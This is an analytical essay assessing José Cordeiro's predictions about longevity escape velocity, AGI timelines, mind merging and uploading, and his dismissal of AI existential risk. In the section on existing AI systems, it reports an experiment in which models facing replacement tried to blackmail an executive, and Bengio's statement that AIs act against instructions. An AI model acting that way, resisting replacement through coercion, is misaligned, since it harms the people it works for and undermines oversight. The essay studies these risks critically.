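Saving children cannot double life expectancy again, because more than 99% of children in rich countries already reach adulthood. Future gains have to come mostly from old people living longer. *Extending maximal human lifespan*, a textbook chapter from Israel's Weizmann Institute, puts the limit at about 120 years and notes that it has not shifted, while the median lifespan rose by 50 years in two centuries. The age of the oldest living person has risen by about a year per decade since 1960, but the longest-lived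 person on record died in 1997, at 122, as Chace points out in *An enthusiastic transhumanist*. Cordeiro can answer that new treatments will break the limit, but then his case depends on those treatments, and the history of life expectancy adds little to it.

### What longevity escape velocity would take

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life for each year that passes. The idea comes from David Gobel, co-founder of the Methuselah Foundation, and the name from the speed a rocket needs to leave the Earth. People who reached that point in reasonable health could, on average, stay ahead of old age for as long as the progress lasted. Chace reports that Cordeiro accepts Kurzweil's date of 2029 for reaching it. If that date is right, living to 2030 should be enough.

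Cordeiro and Wood write that life expectancy in the leading country rises by three months every year. That figure comes from a linear trend, not an exponential one. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest female life expectancy in the world had risen by almost exactly that amount each year since 1840, through the arrival of antibiotics, vaccines and heart surgery. Two doublings would raise the yearly gain from three months to twelve, which makes 2029 sound reasonable, but the gain had stayed about the same for 160 years.

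The figure also applies to newborns, while the people who need escape velocity soonest are much older. In recent official American life tables, a 60-year-old has a life expectancy of about 23 more years and a 1% chance of dying within the year. A 61-year-old has a little over 22 years left. Remaining life expectancy falls by about nine months rather than twelve because the average at 61 leaves out people who died at 60.

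Medicine currently offsets very little of this loss. Remaining life expectancy at 65 in the United States rose from 16.4 years in 1980 to 19.5 in 2023, or just under one month per year, and progress at 60 has been similar. That pace would have to increase about tenfold to stop a 60-year-old's remaining years from shrinking. It would have to increase about fourteenfold to reach the full year gained per year that the definition requires, and Cordeiro's date leaves roughly four years for this.

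Death rates are also falling too slowly to offset ageing. An adult's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each year of age, so medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8% a year just to keep that risk from rising. Rich countries have usually managed 1% to 2% a year.

American life expectancy at birth rose by 1.1 years in 2022, which technically meets the definition, but only because fewer people were dying of Covid-19. A fair test for 2030 would be several consecutive years of such gains among older people, with no recent disaster to recover from.

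Recent research suggests that gains in life expectancy are slowing. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that they had slowed since 1990 in the places with the longest-lived populations and in the United States. José Andrade and colleagues (2025), studying 23 rich countries, forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 will live to 100 on average. Both studies project from past death rates, so they cannot rule out a breakthrough, but they contradict the claim that gains are already accelerating.

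People who work on longevity are more hopeful, though not as hopeful as Cordeiro. *Expectativas realistas de cambios en la esperanza de vida humana promedio*, a survey of experts at a longevity conference, found them optimistic about longer lives, but it concludes that average life expectancy is unlikely to rise by more than 10 years in the next 20. Escape velocity would require a rise of 20 years in that time.

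### AI is close to his schedule and medicine is not

AI has kept up with Cordeiro's dates much better. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the typical respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, so 2029 was a bold date to give in 2014. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. AI agents still fall short of AGI. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 model matched a human professional on 41% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark on which the best score a year earlier was 2.5%. Cordeiro's 2029 date is still open and now looks quite plausible.

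Cordeiro deserves some credit for that, though the date is Kurzweil's, and one of the reasons Cordeiro gave for it was wrong. He told Lampadia that machines would think like people once computers had more transistors than the brain has neurons. The brain has about 86 billion neurons. A desktop computer that Apple released in 2022 had a chip with 114 billion transistors and did not think like a person.

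Cordeiro now expects AI to hasten the end of ageing. He told Iztok-Zapad that he would choose AI if he had to pick one technology for life extension, because it speeds up all the others by finding drugs, predicting the structure of proteins and analysing biological data. AI is likely to speed up laboratory work in this way. But in the same interview he said there was "no ethical alternative" to regulated human trials, which are much harder to speed up.

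His best precedent is the Covid-19 vaccines, which the preface to the English edition praises because scientists developed them in months instead of years. Their trials could be quick because the disease was spreading fast. Pfizer's main trial enrolled over 40,000 people and took less than four months to record the 170 infections it needed to show that the vaccine worked. Researchers testing an anti-ageing drug would have to wait for healthy 60-year-olds to fall ill or die, and only about one in a hundred of them dies each year. A reliable blood test for biological age could shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that people whose score improves live longer, which also takes years.

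Clinics in places with looser rules could offer treatments earlier, but nobody would know any sooner whether those treatments made patients live longer. On *Extrapolate with Rob Hof*, Cordeiro discussed Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone in Honduras, as a home for longevity research that Europe's regulations push away.

Cordeiro and Wood themselves quote the investor Vinod Khosla's estimate that drugs take 10 to 15 years to reach the market and that most fail before then. A treatment that began development in 2027 and succeeded would therefore arrive between 2037 and 2042. That range fits the dates of some other optimists better than Cordeiro's 2030. Wood says before 2040, and the Harvard geneticist George Church says 2037. Cordeiro's later date of 2045 would allow one full round of development and a few extra years, but several treatments would have to succeed at nearly the first attempt and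 work together. Raya, one of the Barcelona scientists, told Clemente that saying 2050 was like saying 2500, or never.

### Did he change his story?

Longevity escape velocity was already in the 2018 Spanish edition of Cordeiro's book, 27 years before his main deadline, so NGD is wrong to accuse him of introducing the idea as his deadlines approached. *La ciencia del transhumanismo*, the 2020 review of the book, describes the idea as part of chapter 4. Cordeiro has kept 2045 as the latest date for optional death, so he did not use the idea to postpone anything. He has also added 2029 or 2030 as an earlier milestone, which will make it possible to prove him wrong 15 years sooner.

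NGD also reports that he now tells people to survive another 15 years until the technology is ready. Counted from 2026, that would put escape velocity in 2041, a delay of more than a decade. But NGD gives no quotation or date for the remark, and it conflicts with the podcast and with the Live Forever Club's *Hilarious, brilliant and deadly serious*, a summary of another interview, both of which have him saying 2030. Kurzweil said 2029 in 2017, while El Cronista's *Viviremos para siempre* has him giving a later limit, before 2035.

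The charge fits some of Cordeiro's smaller forecasts better. In 2014 he expected sequencing a genome to cost ten dollars and take one minute by 2024, but the table in the 2023 edition of his book gives 2029. He moved his date for free internet for everyone from 2020 to 2022 or 2023. He has also repeated that ageing will be controlled in "20 or 30 years", so the earliest date moved from 2034 when he spoke in Huancayo to 2036 when he spoke in Madrid. In the August 2026 interview he called the defeat of ageing a "near-term" project and gave no year.

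## Why he does not fear AI

Cordeiro wants advanced AI soon because he expects it to speed up the search for a cure for ageing. Many AI researchers expect similar benefits but still think the technology could end in catastrophe. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends people's control over their future. People could lose control without anyone dying, if machines came to run governments, armies and economies and this could not be reversed.

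In an interview with Reason in Las Vegas in the summer of 2017, Cordeiro explained why this does not worry him. The interviewer asked about Elon Musk's recent warning to a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Cordeiro granted that there are always negative outcomes and that people must prepare for them, but he didn't say which outcomes he had in mind or how to prepare.

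### Human stupidity

"The problem is not artificial intelligence, the problem is human stupidity," Cordeiro told Reason. Stupidity comes naturally to people, he said, so they need to enhance their intelligence, and AI will help them do it. He was still making this argument in October 2025, at a summit on beneficial AGI in Istanbul. Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025) reports that he called AI a saviour and suggested that AGI could guide humanity towards peace.

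Other Spanish-language writers have said much the same. An essay in the magazine Letras Libres (2024) advised readers to worry about climate change, nuclear weapons, meteorites and human stupidity, but not about AI. It dismissed fears of AI as conjecture and said the future never turns out as prophets of doom predict. That record is less reassuring than it seems, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

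Cordeiro has a point about people, who start wars and ignore warnings without help from machines. But if human judgement is that poor, that is also a reason to worry about AI, because people decide how to build and use it. Glenn (2025), in *Mini Trip Report*, wrote that the Istanbul crowd tended to expect AGI to produce the greatest concentration of power in history, unless decentralised development and international coordination prevented it. An AGI that obeyed every order would still be dangerous if a dictator controlled it.

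The larger gap in the argument is that it does not show that greater intelligence leads to better aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. Making a chess program stronger helps it win but does not give it the goal of making the game enjoyable for its opponent. Intelligence also did not stop physicists from designing the hydrogen bomb.

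Some evidence supports Cordeiro. Eugenio Proto and colleagues (2019) had people play a game in which they could cooperate with a partner or cheat. When the same partners were likely to keep meeting, groups with higher intelligence scores learned to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation declined in the other groups. When partners were less likely to meet again, the difference disappeared. The more intelligent players cooperated because it benefited them, and a machine that no longer needed anything from people might not benefit from cooperating with them.

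Existing AI systems give some reason for concern. Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said in May 2026 that empirical evidence already existed of AI systems acting against instructions. In one 2025 experiment, the AI company Anthropic gave leading models control of a fictional firm's email and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Models from several developers often tried to blackmail him. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave them few other options, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it does show that a capable model can understand what its users want and do something else.

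### Musk, Mars and Google

Cordeiro also questioned whether Musk was really afraid. He told Reason that Musk might want to frighten people into moving to Mars. He pointed out that Musk had just started Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, and was investing in AI himself, so "I guess he's not too worried". Musk was also a friend of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who were betting everything on AI. "I think Google knows what it is doing," Cordeiro said.

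The remark about Mars, which may have been a joke, gets Musk's reasoning backwards. *Vanity Fair* had reported that spring that Musk told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that people needed a colony on Mars partly as a refuge in case AI turned on them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. Neuralink is also poor evidence that Musk was calm about AI, because he had explained in April 2017 that he wanted brain implants partly so that people could keep up with AI rather than be at its mercy.

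People can invest in a technology they fear if they think rivals will build it anyway and would rather have some influence over the result. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A year later he put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 20%. His investments suggest he doesn't think disaster is certain, but they don't show that he thinks it unlikely enough to ignore.

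Musk's friendship with Page is an even worse example. Musk has since said it ended because Page did not take the dangers of AI seriously.

Cordeiro's trust in Google was understandable, since it was the leading AI company in 2017. But knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how to control it, and Google's own experts have said that control is a serious problem. In 2023 Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers. Axios reported in December 2026 that Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed a call in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development.

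Company leaders may have commercial reasons for wanting a slowdown, so their support for one doesn't prove that the danger is real. But it does mean Cordeiro can no longer cite Musk and Google as examples of people who are not worried.

### Good robots in Japan

In his 2019 talk in Madrid, Cordeiro blamed some of the fear of AI on stories. According to La Nación's summary, he said that a computer seems good or bad depending on the story people have in mind. His example of a bad one was Robocop. He contrasted it with Japan and Korea, where he said robots are good and specialists were planning conferences on giving them "human rights". Mindplex reports that in Istanbul he again discussed Japan's acceptance of robots and showed videos of the latest machines.

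He is probably right that culture affects how people feel about robots. Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, a kind and heroic robot who first appeared in a comic in 1952, while many Americans grew up with the Terminator. But feelings in either country are a poor guide to what a machine more capable than people would do, because nobody has encountered one. The main arguments for existential risk are about software that could copy itself, earn money, break into computers and persuade people to act for it, all without a robot body.

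Robocop is also an odd choice of villain. He is the hero of the 1987 film, a murdered policeman whom a company rebuilds as part man and part machine. The company secretly programs him so that he cannot arrest its senior executives. The film is a better warning about Cordeiro's next argument, that people will be safe because they will merge with machines.

### What a merger would have to achieve

Cordeiro expects tiny robots in the brain to connect people's neurons to the cloud. He has also predicted that within two decades people will upload their minds, copying their memories and thought processes into computers. He welcomes the prospect of a successor to humanity. In Istanbul, according to Mindplex, he described the singularity as the time when human and machine intelligence merge. If that happened, people would have no separate machines to fear.

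The timing is a problem for this argument. Cordeiro expects AGI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, while Kurzweil expects the brain robots in the 2030s. Ordinary people would therefore live alongside machines of at least human ability for several years, and perhaps for 16. Brain robots would also need human trials, which take years even when they go well. Neuralink's first human patient, who is paralysed, received his implant in January 2024. It had 1,024 electrodes, whereas the brain has 86 billion neurons. The implant helped him greatly by letting him move a cursor by thought, but that is far less than merging his mind with a machine.

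Even an early merger would not settle whether the human or the machine part was in charge. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip performs billions of operations. As the machine part of a merged mind grew, the biological part would contribute less and less to its decisions. The person would be safe only if the machine part's goals reliably matched their own, and ensuring that is the problem the merger was supposed to solve. Kurzweil himself wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that no purely technical safeguard would hold against a superior intelligence, because it would find a way round anything a lesser one devised.

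A hacker, a government or the company that runs the service could also use the connection to send information into a person's brain. Some people would refuse the implants or be unable to afford them, and an army or a company could still build a separate AI that isn't connected to a human brain.

So merging with AI would remove the danger only if it happened before people built AI they cannot control, kept humans in charge of the machine part, and let them restrain any AI that had not merged with humans. Cordeiro's idea is easier to defend in a more modest form, in which people with better memories and faster thinking might do better research on AI safety if the enhancements arrived in time.

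His enthusiasm for a successor needs a similar qualification. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the singularity in a 1993 essay, predicted that it would end the human era. Few would call it extinction if people gradually chose to become something else, but if machines displaced people who had not agreed to it, that would be the catastrophe that worries AI researchers, however impressive the machines were. The reviewer for Mindplex, who calls giving birth to "superintelligent mind children" a cosmic duty, admits paying little attention to whether AI shares human aims.

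### Whether a copy is the same person

Nobody can yet upload a human mind. In 2024 researchers published a map of all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Even a complete map of a human brain would not be enough, because the copy would also have to reproduce how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

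Suppose engineers manage to upload a woman's mind with a harmless scan. She walks out of the clinic while a copy with all her memories wakes up in a computer. The copy believes that it is her, but she is still outside and still getting older. The upload has created a second person without saving the first. If the scan had destroyed her brain, the copy would be no different, but she would no longer be alive to show that it is someone else.

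Supporters of uploading often answer by proposing a slower procedure. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that did the same job, there would be no obvious moment when the person died. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued differently, saying that survival matters less than people think and that they should care instead about whether someone in the future has their memories, character and intentions. On his view, an upload could be about as good as staying alive, even if it was not strictly the same person.

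Both answers assume that the copy is conscious. Cordeiro sat on a panel in Istanbul about biological and digital ways of extending life. From that discussion, Mindplex highlights the question of whether a simulated brain would preserve consciousness or only mimic it. In Exaudi's *Cyberimmortality*, the Spanish lawyer Albert Cortina asks an unnamed transhumanist whether people would keep their identity in virtual worlds. The transhumanist asserts that "we will continue to be us" without giving an argument.

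Whether uploads are conscious matters for AI risk as well as for optional death. If they are not, a civilisation made up entirely of uploads would be one in which everybody had died.

### His scenario for the Millennium Project

Cordeiro has also contributed to a study that expresses much more worry about AGI than he does. In July 2024 the Millennium Project (2024) announced that five authors were drafting scenarios for how governments might handle AGI up to 2035, ranging "from failure to success". The authors were Cordeiro, David Wood, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the Bulgarian futurist Mariana Todorova and the project's chief executive, Jerome Glenn. The finished report came out on 15 August 2026.

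Cordeiro wrote one of the five. In Istanbul he presented several scenarios he had helped develop. Mindplex summarises one of them but does not say whether it is his own chapter. In it, a robot prevents a nuclear conflict between North and South Korea in 2032 and becomes prime minister of Japan in 2035. The plot resembles his forecast that robot politicians will be running governments by 2035.

A peaceful robot prime minister would be good for Korea, but its safety would depend on how its builders gave it peaceful aims and whether voters could remove it if the builders had made a mistake. People worried about existential risk want both questions answered before anyone puts a machine in office.

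The project's own language is alarming. The Millennium Project's press release (2026) warns that AI could leave humans behind as the Neanderthals were left behind. It quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, as saying that creating AGI before solving the problem of governing it would be "a fatal mistake for human civilization". An earlier release, the University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*, says the stakes could include human extinction. The publisher's description of Glenn's book on the study, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), promises great advances in medicine and longevity if people manage AGI well, and a possible end to civilisation if they don't.

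The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes how 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and guidelines and five models of global governance. The Millennium Project (2025) asked the United Nations for an observatory to track AGI research and give early warnings, a system for certifying that AGI is safe, an international convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency. The Millennium Project's briefing *AGI Background* warns that unregulated future AI "is likely to be a disaster". It proposes that the United States license AGI and that NIST, the government's standards institute, develop simulations to test each system before licensing.

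The briefing's letterhead lists Cordeiro as an ex officio board member, representing the project's Ibero-American network. Someone else held that seat by August 2026. The seat and the scenario don't commit him to every warning, and it makes sense to invite an optimist to a study that includes successful futures. But the project expects a good outcome only if governments act first. His brief concession in 2017 about preparing for negative outcomes is much more consistent with that work than his line about human stupidity is.

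The licensing proposal also resembles the approval process for new drugs. In 2017 Cordeiro told Reason that the heavy regulation of American medicine was "a tragedy", though he has since accepted the need for regulated human trials. The case for testing AGI before release is at least as strong, because a failed AGI, unlike a failed drug, could harm people who never agreed to use it.

### David Wood's more cautious view

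Cordeiro's co-author, Wood, takes the danger much more seriously. In February 2024 he published *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*, which contains four fictional accounts of the transition to AGI. He hoped that all but one would be "self-blocking prophecies", warnings that prevent what they describe. At the Istanbul summit he defended a precautionary approach to AGI in a debate with Goertzel and the philosopher Max More. According to Mindplex, Goertzel did not consider Wood a real "doomer".

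Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025), a review of the summit, reports that a panellist asked why developers don't simply give AI the objective of serving humanity. The reviewer (apparently Wood, since the author's own diagram is credited to him) replies that nobody knows how to program such an objective into the kinds of AI that now dominate. The review therefore recommends controlling the developers before they build an AGI, which it considers easier than controlling a finished one.

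That creates a conflict with the book the two men wrote together. If AI will help cure ageing, any delay would mean many more deaths, which is a better argument for speed than any of the reasons Cordeiro gave in 2017. If slowing AI down for a year delayed the cure by a full year, then on the book's death toll about 36 million people who might have lived would die, a little under half of one per cent of everyone alive. On balance, the delay would still save lives if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point, even without counting future generations. A year of good safety work might well achieve that if the risk is 10% to 20%, as Musk has suggested, but it could not if the risk is as small as Cordeiro seems to think.

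Mindplex's reviewer doubts that people have to choose between safer AI and progress against ageing. Developers could focus on using AI without dangerous features, such as autonomy and a will of its own, to work on ageing. Bengio calls one version of this "Scientist AI". Such AI might be slower or less useful than a fully independent AGI, and rival companies would still be tempted to build the more powerful kind. But Cordeiro's hopes for medicine depend on AI that can discover treatments, and he has not shown that AI would also need to govern Japan to do this.

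### Warnings in Spanish

Jon Hernández, a Spanish populariser of AI with more than 800,000 YouTube subscribers, offers Spanish-speaking audiences the opposite view. Hadad (2026) interviewed him in November for the Argentine news site Infobae, in *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo*. "We are creating a technology that we don't understand," he said, and he warned about weak regulation and threats to cybersecurity. He said he was already reporting scientists' concerns about the speed of development when he started his channel in 2023. He also talked about how AI could improve medicine and lengthen lives, so he shares some of Cordeiro's hopes.

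Hernández was giving his own view of AI, not replying to Cordeiro. Cordeiro's main Spanish-language critics have focused on ageing and his credentials, and much less on his reasons for not fearing AI.
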